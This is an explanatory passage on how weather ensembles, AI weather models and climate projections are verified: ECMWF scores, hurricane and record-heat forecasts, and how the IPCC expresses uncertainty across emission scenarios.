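The score stays proper because the weight depends on the threshold z and not on what happened. In the last column of the table, w(z) is 1 above 1.64 and 0 below it. Every case is scored, including those in which nothing extreme occurred, and the extremist scores far worse than the others. But the perfect forecaster scores only slightly better than the one who always gives the long-run distribution. Lerch and colleagues tested how often each score identified the better of two forecasts and found no clear advantage for the weighted scores.

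The choice of cases can affect how well a forecast scores. On 120 observed extreme events, Fahad and Singh's ensemble for the coming weeks had a better CRPS than the physics-based forecast it started from. But over all cases, its Brier skill for heavy rain was close to zero after the first week. They concluded that they had improved the upper end of the forecast distribution but had not produced calibrated probabilities of rare events.

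## How well have weather ensembles done?

ECMWF checks its ensemble against observations every day and publishes the scores every year. One headline score is the share of forecasts that miss badly. For temperature two metres above the ground, a bad miss is a forecast with a continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) above 5 K, equivalent to an error of more than 5 °C in a single-valued forecast. Haiden and colleagues report that this share fell from about 7 per cent to 3 per cent over the 20 years to 2025. For someone who gets one forecast a day, that is a drop from about 26 bad misses a year to 11. Bad misses are about twice as common in winter as in summer. For wind, where the limit is 4 metres per second, the share fell from a little under 4 per cent to 3 per cent in recent years.

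Some of the latest gain came from the upgrade of 12 November 2024, which introduced SPP. Haiden and Chevallier, in *Forecast performance 2025*, call it the largest improvement in the ensemble's upper-air scores from a single upgrade since 2011. In the northern winter, the CRPS for temperature near the ground improved by 11 per cent one day ahead but by only 2 per cent ten days ahead. For wind the figures were 12 and 6 per cent, and rainfall forecasts improved by 1 per cent at most. These gains can't all be attributed to SPP, because ECMWF made many other changes, including using more temperature readings from weather stations in its analysis.

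A year of easily predicted weather can also improve the scores. ECMWF therefore compares its ensemble with forecasts for the same days from the unchanging model version behind ERA5, its reanalysis. It puts a normal curve around each of these single forecasts, based on the errors of the previous 30 days. After the upgrade, the ensemble's lead over this benchmark five days ahead was the largest so far, so easy weather alone does not explain the improvement.

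The next upgrade, on 12 May 2026, had more mixed results. *IFS Cycle 50r1 and AIFS v2* (Chevallier, Clare and Lang, 2026) reports tests in which ensemble forecasts of temperature, humidity and cloud near the ground improved by 1 to 5 per cent, except that temperature forecasts for the tropics got worse by a similar amount. Wind and rain forecasts got worse by 1 to 3 per cent, partly because the developers had reduced the ensemble's spread. The ensemble had scored better with its implausibly windy members, so a good score doesn't guarantee that each member is believable.

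### Does the spread match the error?

In the winter of 2024–25, the spread of ECMWF's ensemble matched its error very closely for the height of the 500-hectopascal surface over the northern hemisphere outside the tropics. For temperature at 850 hectopascals, about 1.5 kilometres up, the spread was too small, by more than in earlier years.

These are seasonal averages, but an ensemble is also supposed to show which days are uncertain. To check this, ECMWF groups its forecasts by spread and calculates each group's average error. Six days ahead, the groups with more spread had correspondingly larger errors. One day ahead, the relationship was only moderate, so the spread is less useful for judging how far to trust tomorrow's forecast than next week's.

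Too little spread is a bigger problem near the ground. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, examined ECMWF's forecasts of temperature over land in 2022. The spread was 65 to 70 per cent of the error at short lead times and about 88 per cent five days ahead. The actual temperature was above every member's forecast far more often than it was below every member's forecast. ECMWF has upgraded its ensemble several times since 2022, so today's figures may be better. Palmer writes that underdispersion, or too little spread, "has dogged ensemble forecasting ever since" Hollingsworth's experiments with random noise.

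The Extreme Forecast Index, which compares the day's ensemble members with the model climate, has done well in ECMWF's own test of whether the index is higher before extreme days than before other days. Four days ahead, its skill for wind reached a new high in 2025, both in Europe and across the northern hemisphere outside the tropics. Its skill for rain also reached new highs. Its skill for temperature has been fairly flat, but at a higher level. The test counts a day as extreme if it is above the 95th percentile of the station's climate, which happens about 18 days a year. This gives the test plenty of cases, but it is weak evidence of how well the index would predict a once-in-a-century storm.

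### One run, many runs, many centres

Suppose an ensemble's forecast distribution is correct and normal, with standard deviation σ. A single run drawn at random from it misses by 1.13σ on average, while the ensemble mean misses by 0.80σ, nearly a third less. The CRPS of the full distribution is 0.56σ, half the single run's score. In practice, the ensemble's advantage is smaller early in the forecast, because a weather service's main single run starts from its best analysis and is more accurate than a random member.

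Results in practice are consistent with this. When Haiden and colleagues compared forecasts of the 500-hectopascal surface, the ensemble mean did best, ECMWF's physics-based single run did worst, and two single-run AI models came in between. Hurricane track forecasts provide similar but weaker evidence. In the US National Hurricane Center's *Forecast Verification Report*, Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) describe the mean of the US global ensemble as a fair performer in the Atlantic in 2025 and the single run of the US global model as among the least skilful. The gap between the two was small over 2023 to 2025.

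Weather services can also compare their ensembles with one another. Since October 2006 they have stored their forecasts in a shared archive called TIGGE, which holds forecasts from 13 centres, according to ECMWF's *TIGGE at 20* (2026). Haiden and colleagues used the archive to compare rainfall forecasts, and ECMWF was ahead from the fifth day but weaker than some other centres before that. For temperature near the ground, ECMWF came second to the German weather service at short range and first after that. The centres store their forecasts on coarser grids than they run them on, and may average them differently, which can affect the short-range scores.

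The founders of TIGGE also wanted to find out whether combining centres improves a forecast. In principle it depends on how similar the errors are and how unequal the models are. If two unbiased models have typical errors σ₁ and σ₂, with correlation ρ between them, the mean squared error of their average is

(σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂) / 4

Averaging two models' forecasts helps when the models are about equally good and make different mistakes. If their errors are equally large on average and have a correlation of 0.5, averaging reduces the mean squared error by 25 per cent. But if one model's typical error is half the other's, with the same correlation, the average has a mean squared error 75 per cent larger than the better model's.

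From 2023 to 2025, the most accurate track guidance for Atlantic hurricanes came from three methods that combine several models, two of them more elaborate than a plain average. The best individual model, ECMWF's, had about 5 per cent less skill. In 2025, however, a much better forecast became available, the average of an AI ensemble from Google DeepMind. It slightly outperformed the official forecasts at lead times of 12 to 72 hours, and the official forecasts outperformed the combinations.

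### Learned ensembles against physics

ECMWF runs a physics-based ensemble and a learned one, AIFS ENS, side by side, which allows an unusually fair comparison. According to Haiden and Chevallier, the AI forecasts typically have errors 5 to 15 per cent smaller for most variables in the medium range. For rain the improvement is about 10 per cent, equivalent to half a day to a day of extra lead time. The first version of AIFS ENS was better by as much as 25 per cent in some comparisons, but worse for temperature at 100 hectopascals, roughly 16 kilometres up.

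Haiden and colleagues found that the lead of AI models over physics-based ones tends to shrink over the years unless developers retrain the AI models on recent analyses.

In May 2026 ECMWF introduced version 2 of AIFS, which improved some things that the usual scores don't measure. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that the single-run version now has realistic rising and sinking air in the tropics, whereas its predecessor's vertical winds were too strong near the top of the atmosphere. Correcting this did not directly improve the verification scores, so the older model had been scoring well with a circulation that was partly wrong. The new single-run version also forecasts waves, with errors in wave height about 10 per cent smaller than the physics-based system's.

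The Arctic is still a weak spot. *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) compared the single-run versions for January to March 2026, each starting from the analysis of its own period. In parts of the Arctic, the new version's temperature errors near the ground were 30 per cent larger than the old one's. AIFS ENS had the same problem. But these errors were measured against an ECMWF analysis, which had itself changed because of a new treatment of snow on sea ice. When the developers compared the forecasts with observations instead, AIFS ENS version 2 was still generally better in the Arctic than the physics-based ensemble.

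Google's newer global ensemble, WeatherNext 2, is trained on a form of the CRPS rather than by diffusion. Google reports that it improves on GenCast by around 10 to 20 per cent. In independent tests on temperatures over land in 2022, Wessel and colleagues found that GenCast's CRPS three days ahead was 17 per cent better than that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, and WeatherNext 2's was 25 per cent better. Much of this advantage is possible without a new model, since correcting the physics-based ensemble with nonhomogeneous Gaussian regression improved its CRPS by 14 per cent.

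### Hurricanes: where they go and how strong they get

Forecasting hurricane tracks is one of the field's great successes. In the Atlantic, official track errors one to three days ahead have fallen by about 75 per cent in a couple of decades. In 2025 the average error was 37 kilometres at 12 hours ahead and 300 kilometres at five days. At two to two and a half days, errors were 72 per cent smaller than those of a simple statistical model based only on the storm's recent behaviour and past storms. The official forecasters also publish the probability that a storm will form. In 2025 their 48-hour probabilities were generally well calibrated, but their seven-day probabilities were somewhat too low at the lower end of the range.

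Strength is harder to forecast. In 2025, errors in forecasting the strength of Atlantic storms were larger than the previous five-year average, particularly when storms intensified rapidly. Rapid intensification usually means that the maximum wind rises by at least 30 knots (about 35 miles per hour) within 24 hours.

ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, forecast tropical cyclone tracks better than its physics-based model in 2025, but Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) describes its intensity forecasts as having essentially no skill. Haiden and Chevallier also found that AIFS makes cyclones too weak. In August 2026, Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, still described underestimating cyclone intensity as a persistent tendency of AI weather models.

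The grid may contribute to this weakness, but the training data may matter more. Boxes about 31 kilometres wide are too coarse to represent the core of a hurricane, yet Google DeepMind's cyclone model uses 28-kilometre boxes and doesn't have the same problem. Its developers trained it on global weather data and on records of nearly 5,000 historical storms, including expert estimates of each storm's strength. A model trained only on reanalyses learns from storms that are weaker than the real ones. The developers say they do not fully understand why their model does so well at this resolution.

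Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), which accompanied a paper in *Nature*, claims that the model's three-day forecasts of track, strength and wind structure are about as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The company tested this on storms from 2023 and 2024. The National Hurricane Center's figures for 2025 support the claim that the track forecasts are excellent, though in the Atlantic the model was only slightly more accurate than the centre's own forecasters. In 2026, up to 6 September, it was again the best public model for track, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026).

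Two storms show how much forecast accuracy can vary. In October 2023, Hurricane Otis grew from a tropical storm to a category 5 hurricane in about a day and then struck Acapulco, on Mexico's Pacific coast. Official forecasts a day ahead predicted a much weaker storm, and the model output gave forecasters little reason to expect such strength. Two years later, Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica, also at category 5. According to slides from NOAA, the parent agency of the National Hurricane Center, forecasters predicted five days before landfall that Melissa would strengthen rapidly to category 4. A day later they predicted that it would cross western Jamaica as a major hurricane, and the position they forecast was only 20 kilometres off.

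The forecasts for Hurricane Melissa suggest that the models have improved, but one success doesn't show that they would predict another storm like Otis. Google DeepMind has increased its ensemble from 50 members to 1,000, partly to capture rare cases of rapid intensification. The larger ensemble is less likely to miss such a case by chance, but if the model can't simulate a storm strengthening fast enough, all thousand runs will miss it.

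### Heat that breaks records

Learned models appear to be weak at forecasting record-breaking weather because they are trained only on weather that has already happened. Physics-based models should not share this weakness, since the equations of motion still hold when a record is broken. In a 2026 study of record-breaking heat, cold and wind, Zhang and colleagues compared ECMWF's high-resolution single run with three AI models that also produce single forecasts: GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. The AI models underestimated how often records were broken and by how much, and their errors grew with the margin. Zhang and colleagues concluded that such models are structurally limited in their ability to extrapolate.

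Two groups objected to the comparison in replies published in October 2026. These AI models minimise squared error, so they forecast something close to the average of the possible outcomes, whereas ECMWF's single run is one possible outcome and can overshoot. A test on days that turned out to be records favours the forecast that overshoots, for the reason Lerch and colleagues gave in their study of the forecaster's dilemma. Wessel and colleagues found the same effect within the physics-based system. On record days, the single run was warmer than the ensemble mean in more than 80 per cent of cases and had a much smaller error, although both came from the same model.

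The fairer test compares ensembles with ensembles and counts every day. Wessel and colleagues did this for temperatures over land in 2022. They defined a record as any value above the highest in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for the same place, month and time of day. The table gives improvements for forecasts three days ahead, and the ranges cover lead times from 12 hours to five days.

| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for records | Records warmer than every member | Records observed for each one forecast |
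|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based, raw | reference | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| Physics-based, corrected | 14% | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| GenCast | 21% | 11–21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% | 0.97 |

About two in five records were more extreme than every member of the raw physics-based ensemble. One was the heat in London on 19 July 2022, when every member of the forecast made three and a half days earlier was too cool. Even a perfect ensemble would miss some of these records, because the researchers chose the days knowing that records had been set. But the learned ensembles missed far fewer of the same records.

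The number of misses is not enough to judge a forecast, as the last column shows. The statistical correction missed as few records as the AI models did, but it forecast about 40 per cent more records than occurred, whereas the AI models did not forecast too many. Wessel and colleagues suspect that the tails of the correction's normal curve are too heavy for forecasting records.

The version of WeatherNext 2 that made the archived forecasts for 2022 had trained on weather up to 2021, so a temperature above the maximum for 1979 to 2017 was not necessarily new to it. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, avoided this problem by counting only values beyond everything in ERA5 from 1979 to 2021. They compared four learned ensembles with the physics-based one, from two to ten days ahead, and measured the margin by which each value broke the old record. The learned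 ensembles were better for heat and cold at almost every lead time and margin, although their advantage narrowed as lead time increased. Their advantage for heat grew with the margin, while their advantage for wind shrank at larger margins and longer lead times.

The two replies disagree about what is wrong with the physics-based ensemble. Wessel and colleagues found that it forecast too few heat records, while Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it forecast too many of the most extreme ones, which explains part of the AI models' growing advantage. Both may be right, because the first group checked forecasts against ECMWF's operational analysis and the second mainly used ERA5. Van Velthoven and colleagues also re-examined single forecasts for 2020 and found that changing the reference data alone could reverse the ranking of the models.

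I don't think either reply proves that neural networks can forecast weather unlike any they have seen. A July record in London may be an ordinary afternoon in Madrid, and a global model has learned from both places. Each study also covers only one year. The single-run AI models still have a practical problem, because someone who relies on one for a heat warning will get a forecast that is too cool, whatever the statistical reason.

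### Rain from a change of input

A learned model can also fail when the weather is ordinary but its input has changed. Soon after ECMWF put the single-run AIFS into operation in February 2025, its forecasts began to show blobs of rain far from any real weather system, which ECMWF's staff called "Rain Pox". Pinnington (2026), in *Adding Land Variables to the AIFS and introduction to Direct Observation Prediction*, traces the fault to an upgrade of the physics-based system that changed the soil moisture values in the analysis from which AIFS starts. Rain makes soil wet, and soil moisture has a weaker effect on rain in return. AIFS had learned an unphysical relationship between the two, which did no visible harm as long as the soil data resembled its training data.

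ECMWF corrected the soil data and retrained the model with less weight on predicting soil moisture, which encouraged it to learn mainly that rain wets the soil. The scores improved slightly. The good scores before the change had not revealed the fault, because the test data had the same soil moisture patterns as the training data.

### Thunderstorms and seasons

Forecasts of showers and thunderstorms are poor for a different reason. Even the 9-kilometre grid of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble is too coarse for a single storm cloud, so a formula called a parametrisation estimates the rain. Until May 2026, the ensemble produced too much of this rain over the sea and too little inland when the wind blew towards the coast. Because the members shared the formula, they shared the error, and the spread between them could not reveal it. Chevallier and colleagues explain that the new version lets the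 wind carry some of the rain along. In a forecast for Wales almost five days ahead, this brought the rain further inland.

Rain in general is hard to forecast. After about a week, ECMWF's probability forecasts of daily rainfall outside the tropics are less than 10 per cent better than climatology. ECMWF's member states noted in October 2025 that scores for heavy summer rain in Europe had changed little for some time and were only starting to improve.

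Beyond two weeks, an ensemble may still predict whether a month or season will be warmer or wetter than usual, but it can't forecast the weather on a particular day. This skill comes mainly from the slowly changing ocean, especially El Niño and La Niña, the warm and cool phases of the tropical Pacific. In 2025 the Pacific provided little predictability, and Haiden and Chevallier call the skill of ECMWF's seasonal forecasts modest. The forecasts captured the large-scale pattern of summer temperatures but missed a cold winter in North America. They did worse in the southern hemisphere, especially over Australia.

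Seasonal rainfall forecasts have a particularly uneven record. Weisheimer and Palmer (2014), in *On the reliability of seasonal climate forecasts*, graded ECMWF's seasonal forecasts of temperature and rainfall on a five-point scale of reliability. The grades varied widely between regions, and forecasts of summer rainfall in northern Europe scored exceptionally badly. ECMWF has since replaced the system they tested, so the grades are out of date.

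### What the good forecasts have in common

Seasonal forecasts are still hard to check, though that system is no longer in use, because northern Europe has only one summer a year. If an ensemble gives a 60 per cent chance of a wet summer in eight years out of 30, anything from two to seven wet summers in those eight years is compatible with a correct forecast. A temperature forecast for tomorrow can be checked at thousands of weather stations within a day. Readings from neighbouring stations and successive days are not independent, but a forecaster can still detect a bias within months and correct it. The 14 per cent improvement in the heat study came from using such a record of past errors to correct the ensemble.

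Known physics has been less of an advantage than one might have expected. The physics-based ensemble missed more heat records than ensembles of learned models given no equations. Physics seems to help most when conditions change, because a model that calculates rain from moist, rising air is unlikely to respond to revised soil data by producing rain far from any weather system. Learned models depend more on the future resembling the past, including in how their input data are made.

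Heat that is new to one city has precedents in others, which may be why the learned ensembles handled it. A storm that strengthens as fast as Otis has few precedents anywhere, so there is little data for training the models or statistically correcting their forecasts.

Thunderstorms occur every day somewhere, and forecasters understand much of their physics and have an enormous archive of past cases, but they still can't say on Monday which village will have a storm on Thursday. They can use the archive and a long record of checked forecasts to give a reliable probability, such as 20 per cent for every village in the district.

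## How do climate scientists report futures whose odds they cannot check?

A weather forecaster can check a 20 per cent chance of a thunderstorm against what happened after hundreds of similar forecasts. Nobody can check a projection of the 2090s this way, because that decade will come only once and sea wall designers must choose a height long before then. Climate scientists still run ensembles for such questions, but they disagree about what the spread of the results means.

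### Why averages are easier than days

A forecaster can say that July in Paris will be warmer than January, but not what the temperature will be on 14 July next year. The difference between the seasons depends on how much sunlight arrives, while the temperature on one day depends on the path the weather takes. Climate projections likewise concern averages and frequencies over many years, and how these shift when the planet gains or loses energy. Palmer recalls that monthly forecasters in the 1980s already relied on a similar idea, that averages over a month and a large region can stay partly predictable after daily weather has become unpredictable.

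A simple energy budget explains most of the global warming in such projections. Extra carbon dioxide reduces the heat that the Earth loses to space. Scientists call the resulting imbalance a radiative forcing, F, and measure it in watts per square metre. For each degree of warming, the planet sends about λ more watts per square metre back to space, so it stops warming when

F = λT, or T = F/λ

Doubling carbon dioxide produces a forcing of about 3.7 watts per square metre. If λ is 1.2, the eventual warming, called the equilibrium climate sensitivity, is about 3.1 °C. The oceans take centuries to warm fully, so scientists also use the transient climate response, which is the warming at the moment of doubling if carbon dioxide rises by 1 per cent a year. Today's weather does not appear in the formula, so errors in measuring it hardly matter. But an error in λ affects every year of the projection,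 and running the model from more starting states won't reveal it.

### Three sources of uncertainty

*The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions* (Hawkins and Sutton, 2009) splits the uncertainty in temperature projections into three parts. Internal variability is the natural fluctuation of the climate, which can reverse a warming trend for a decade or so. Model uncertainty is the disagreement between models given the same forcing. Scenario uncertainty comes from not knowing what people will emit, so each projection depends on an assumed course of future emissions, called a scenario.

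They took 15 climate models, each run once under three emission scenarios, and fitted a smooth curve to each of the 45 runs. The scatter of a run around its curve gave the internal variability. The differences between models' curves within one scenario gave the model uncertainty, and the differences between the scenarios' average curves gave the scenario uncertainty. Assuming that the three do not interact, the total variance is their sum:

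total = internal variability + model uncertainty + scenario uncertainty

For the next decade, internal variability made up 40 to 60 per cent of the total uncertainty in most regions. By the fourth decade, model uncertainty was the largest part almost everywhere, and it exceeded 70 per cent at high latitudes, where models disagree about feedbacks such as melting ice. By the ninth decade, the choice of scenario was the largest source of uncertainty over much of the globe.

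Lehner, Deser and colleagues (2020) repeated the calculation with newer models in *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6*. CMIP5 and CMIP6 are the fifth and sixth rounds of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, in which modelling centres around the world run the same experiments. The table gives the shares of uncertainty at each place, averaged over the globe, with internal variability as the remainder.

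| Decade | Internal variability, CMIP5 / CMIP6 | Models, CMIP5 / CMIP6 | Scenarios, CMIP5 / CMIP6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2024 | 55% / 58% | 14% / 40% | 31% / 2% |
| 2045–2054 | 9% / 9% | 26% / 65% | 65% / 26% |
| 2085–2094 | 2% / 1% | 24% / 45% | 74% / 54% |

The two rounds used scenarios with a similar range of forcing, but results differed more between the CMIP6 models, so the share due to scenarios fell. The CMIP5 scenarios also started in 2006 rather than 2015, so they had already separated by the first decade in the table. These shares therefore depend on the experiment as well as on the climate.

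How much each source contributes to the uncertainty also depends on what the reader wants to know. For rainfall, emissions scenarios contribute little in most places, even at the end of the century. In winter rainfall near Seattle, internal variability still accounts for over 70 per cent of the uncertainty by then, so even perfect knowledge of emissions and a perfect model would leave most of it. Readers who need local detail also have to convert a global model's coarse output to a finer scale, which Giorgi (2010), in *Uncertainties in climate change projections, from the global to the regional scale*, counts as a further source of uncertainty.

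### A different ensemble for each source

Modellers measure internal variability by running one model many times under one scenario, changing only the starting state. This is close to a weather ensemble, except that nobody expects any member to match the weather of a particular year. Averaging the members cancels most of the natural fluctuations and leaves the model's response to the forcing. The scatter around that average is the model's internal variability.

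Lehner and colleagues used seven such large ensembles, with 16 to 100 members each, to test the curve-fitting method of 2009. They treated the members of a single ensemble as if they came from different models and fitted a curve to each. Model uncertainty should have been zero, because every member came from the same model. But for temperature in the British Isles, the method attributed between 10 and 50 per cent of the total uncertainty to differences between models when the error was largest. A single run can drift for decades by chance, and a curve fitted to it can include that drift in the estimated response to emissions.

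Large ensembles also have a weakness, because a model can simulate too much or too little natural variability. For summer rainfall over the Sahel, the estimated contribution of internal variability in the first half of the century ranges from 40 to 80 per cent across the seven models. In Hawkins and Sutton's models, global temperature varied more from decade to decade than it did in the observations, with a standard deviation of about 0.05 °C against 0.02 °C. There is only one observed history to compare the models with, and it is too short to establish how much variability is correct.

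For model uncertainty, scientists compare models from different centres. Researchers often call the collection an "ensemble of opportunity", because it contains whatever the centres happened to build. The models also share computer code, formulas and ideas, so their errors tend to be alike. If n models have equally large errors, and the correlation between any two is ρ, their average is only as accurate as that of

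n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent models. With 28 models and a correlation of 0.3, that is about three. Nobody knows the true correlation for the climate of the 2090s, so a reader can't tell how much evidence it is when 28 models agree.

Modellers can also vary the uncertain constants in one model's formulas. Palmer criticised this method at the Met Office because it leaves the form of the equations unchanged. In the largest early experiment, climateprediction.net, members of the public ran versions of a Met Office model on their home computers. David Stainforth and colleagues reported in 2005 that versions about as realistic as other models of the time had climate sensitivities ranging from below 2 °C to above 11 °C.

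### How the IPCC states a range

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published its most recent full assessment of the physical science in 2021. For a middle scenario called SSP2-4.5, it gave a best estimate of 2.7 °C of warming by 2081–2100, compared with 1850–1900, and a "very likely" range of 2.1 to 3.5 °C. SSP2 refers to a storyline about society, and 4.5 is the approximate forcing in 2100 in watts per square metre.

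The IPCC defines its likelihood terms as ranges of probability. "Virtually certain" means a probability of at least 99 per cent, "very likely" at least 90 and "likely" at least 66. "About as likely as not" covers 33 to 66 per cent, and "unlikely", "very unlikely" and "exceptionally unlikely" mean at most 33, 10 and 1 per cent. IPCC authors also rate their confidence in a finding, from very low to very high, based on the amount and quality of the evidence and how well it agrees. David Budescu and colleagues found in 2009 that readers of IPCC sentences took the likelihood terms to mean less extreme probabilities than the IPCC had defined, even when they could see the definitions.

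All these probabilities are conditional on the emissions path. If emissions follow SSP2-4.5, the warming has at least a 90 per cent probability of falling between 2.1 and 3.5 °C. The IPCC gave no probability that emissions would follow that path.

A weather service could get a first estimate of such a range by counting ensemble members. The IPCC did not do this in 2021 because several CMIP6 models warmed too fast. The models' climate sensitivities ran from about 1.8 to 5.6 °C. Based on past warming, ancient climates and the physics of feedbacks, the IPCC judged that the true value was likely between 2.5 and 4 °C. It therefore adjusted the models' projections using observed warming and combined them with a simple climate model tuned to its own assessment of sensitivity.

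Hawkins and Sutton's weighting scheme of 2009 shows how past warming can be used. A model that warmed by x when the observed warming was x₀ gets the weight

w = 1 / (x₀ + |x − x₀|)

If the observed warming is 0.25 °C, a model that reproduces it exactly gets a weight of 4, and one that warms twice as much gets a weight of 2. Lehner and colleagues applied a version of this weighting to the newer models, using the trend from 1981 to 2014. Models that warmed faster in those years usually also warmed faster over the century, with a correlation of 0.79 in CMIP6 and 0.53 in CMIP5. The weighting narrowed the range more in CMIP6, as expected if some of its models were too sensitive. But scientists have to judge how sharply to penalise a model, and they can't independently test the result with the same data they used to set the weights.

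In *Climate simulations: recognize the "hot model" problem* (2022), Zeke Hausfather and four other climate scientists warned that many researchers were still giving all the CMIP6 models equal weight in their averages. Studies of crops or floods that did this would project damage too early. The scientists suggested leaving out models with a transient climate response outside 1.4 to 2.2 °C, or reporting impacts at a given level of warming, such as 2 °C, instead of in a given year.

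The IPCC had also departed from the raw count in its 2013 report, but in the opposite direction. It called the range containing the middle 90 per cent of models only "likely", meaning a probability of at least 66 per cent, because the models might share errors. In both reports, the final probability came from expert judgement about the ensemble.

### Should scenarios have probabilities?

In 2000 the IPCC published 40 emission scenarios and declined to say which were more likely. Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford University, objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001). He argued that people have to know how likely a given amount of warming is before they can decide what to do about it. If the experts gave no probabilities, he warned, less informed readers would supply their own, perhaps by treating all the scenarios as equally likely.

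The weights make a large difference. The table gives the IPCC's 2021 ranges for 2081–2100 and a rough chance of exceeding 3 °C, calculated by fitting half a normal curve to each side of the best estimate.

| Scenario | Best estimate | Very likely range | Rough chance of more than 3 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1-2.6 | 1.8 °C | 1.3–2.4 °C | below 1% |
| SSP2-4.5 | 2.7 °C | 2.1–3.5 °C | 27% |
| SSP3-7.0 | 3.6 °C | 2.8–4.6 °C | 89% |
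| SSP5-8.5 | 4.4 °C | 3.3–5.7 °C | 98% |

The chance of exceeding 3 °C is 39 per cent if the first three scenarios get equal weight, but about 20 per cent if they get weights of 50, 40 and 10 per cent. Readers can't determine from climate science alone which weights are right.

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the IPCC's scenarios, replied to Schneider two months later in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001). They wanted researchers to study all the potential outcomes rather than guess which was most likely. Natural scientists can estimate probabilities from repeated measurements, but the century's social and technical development happens only once. It also depends on decisions people have yet to make, perhaps after reading the projections.

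Which side is right depends partly on who is using the scenarios. A government choosing its climate policy can use them to see what would follow from each option, and it doesn't need a probability for its own choice. A harbour authority in Bangladesh has almost no influence on global emissions, so it has to treat them like any other risk. To apply the cost-loss rule to a higher wall, it needs a probability, which scenarios without weights don't provide.

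The scenarios for CMIP7, the current round of model runs, still have no probabilities, but their designers decided which futures to leave out. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) calls the emissions in SSP5-8.5 implausible because renewable energy has become cheaper, countries have adopted climate policies and recent emissions have grown too slowly. Emissions since 2020 have also ruled out many of the old low-emissions scenarios.

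Van Vuuren and colleagues define a plausible scenario as one with a non-negligible likelihood, and add that "plausibility is a subjective judgment". Of the seven new scenarios, High is "as high as plausible" and assumes that countries roll back their climate policies. Medium keeps policies as they stood in 2025, and Very Low keeps warming as close to 1.5 °C as its designers think feasible. Van Vuuren and colleagues expect readers to consider the extremes less likely than the middle. They decline to say how much less likely, because existing methods for assigning probabilities to emissions require judgements that the research community does not share.

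*The apocalypse machine rolls on*, a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, objected that an earlier set of six proposed scenarios would appear without any formal evaluation of their plausibility. The published scenario paper gives its criteria and reasons, and it went through public review. But calling some scenarios plausible and others implausible is a crude statement of probability, and nobody can check it later without a number.

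Modelling centres ran all seven of Lehner and colleagues' large ensembles under the predecessor of SSP5-8.5, but only one under lower scenarios as well. Much of the best data on natural variability therefore describes a future that scenario designers now reject. The choice of scenarios also affects the measured uncertainty. The best estimates of warming under SSP1-2.6, SSP2-4.5 and SSP5-8.5 have a variance of 1.16. Replacing SSP5-8.5 with SSP3-7.0 reduces it to 0.54 without any new knowledge of the climate.

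Van Vuuren and colleagues' central estimates of warming in 2100 under the new scenarios range from about 1.5 to almost 3.5 °C. Under the High scenario, warming could still exceed 4 °C if the climate is more sensitive than expected, according to *Scenarios for CMIP7*, an explainer from IAMC, a consortium of the modellers who build such scenarios.

The projections also rest on less obvious assumptions. The emission paths assume that climate change does no damage to the economy, which is least believable in the High scenario. The projections also assume that volcanic activity settles at its long-term average, with no individual eruptions. Earlier rounds fixed the concentration of carbon dioxide in advance, which left out the uncertainty about how much of it forests and oceans will absorb. Most CMIP7 runs will instead fix the emissions and let each model calculate the concentration. This may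 widen the ranges, because they will include that uncertainty.

### How past projections turned out

Some climate model projections are now old enough to check. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with the global temperatures that followed, in most cases up to 2017. A projection was counted as consistent with observations if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the projected and observed warming rates included zero. Ten of the 17 were consistent, four projected too much warming and three projected too little.

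A projection can fail this test because its model responds wrongly to the forcing, or because its authors assumed the wrong emissions. To separate the two errors, Hausfather and colleagues also compared the warming per unit of forcing, scaled to a doubling of carbon dioxide:

implied transient response = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing)

By this measure, 14 of the 17 were consistent with observations.

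The best-known case is James Hansen's 1988 projection, which he presented to the US Congress. His middle scenario, which he thought the most plausible, overestimated later warming by about 54 per cent. But forcing in that scenario grew 27 per cent faster than it did in reality, mainly because the scenario included too much methane and too many halocarbons. Adjusting for this difference (1.54 divided by 1.27) reduces the overestimate to about 21 per cent, which is within the margin of error.

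Errors can also cancel, as they did in several 1970s models whose temperatures came out about right. These models left out the slow uptake of heat by the oceans, so they warmed too quickly for a given forcing. They also left out every influence except carbon dioxide, so their forcing was too small.

The improvement from ten to 14 is encouraging but overstates what the correction achieved. The average skill score, relative to an assumption of no change, was 0.69 on both measures. Nobody has measured the real forcing precisely, especially the part due to small particles in the air, so the second comparison has wider error margins and is easier to pass. The correction is also debatable because equal forcings from different causes don't always produce equal warming, as RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, explained.

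A conditional forecast has the form "if forcing follows this path, temperature will follow that one". The first comparison tests the forcing path and the temperature response together, while the second tests only the response. The models have predicted that response well for global temperature over a few decades. This is evidence for the physics, particularly since many scientists in the early 1970s thought the world had been cooling.

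The test of the 17 projections did not check probabilities. Most of the projections were single lines, so nobody can count how often the truth fell inside a stated 90 per cent range. They also covered overlapping years on one planet, which makes them much less informative than 17 independent trials. The test did not cover regional rainfall or any of the other local changes that planners ask about.

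### When is spread a probability?

Weather forecasters need a long record of errors to turn an ensemble's spread into a reliable probability. Seasonal forecasters lack such a record, and their forecasts have sometimes been very unreliable. Hawkins and Sutton warn that their analysis measures how far models differ from one another, which may not be how far the models are from the truth.

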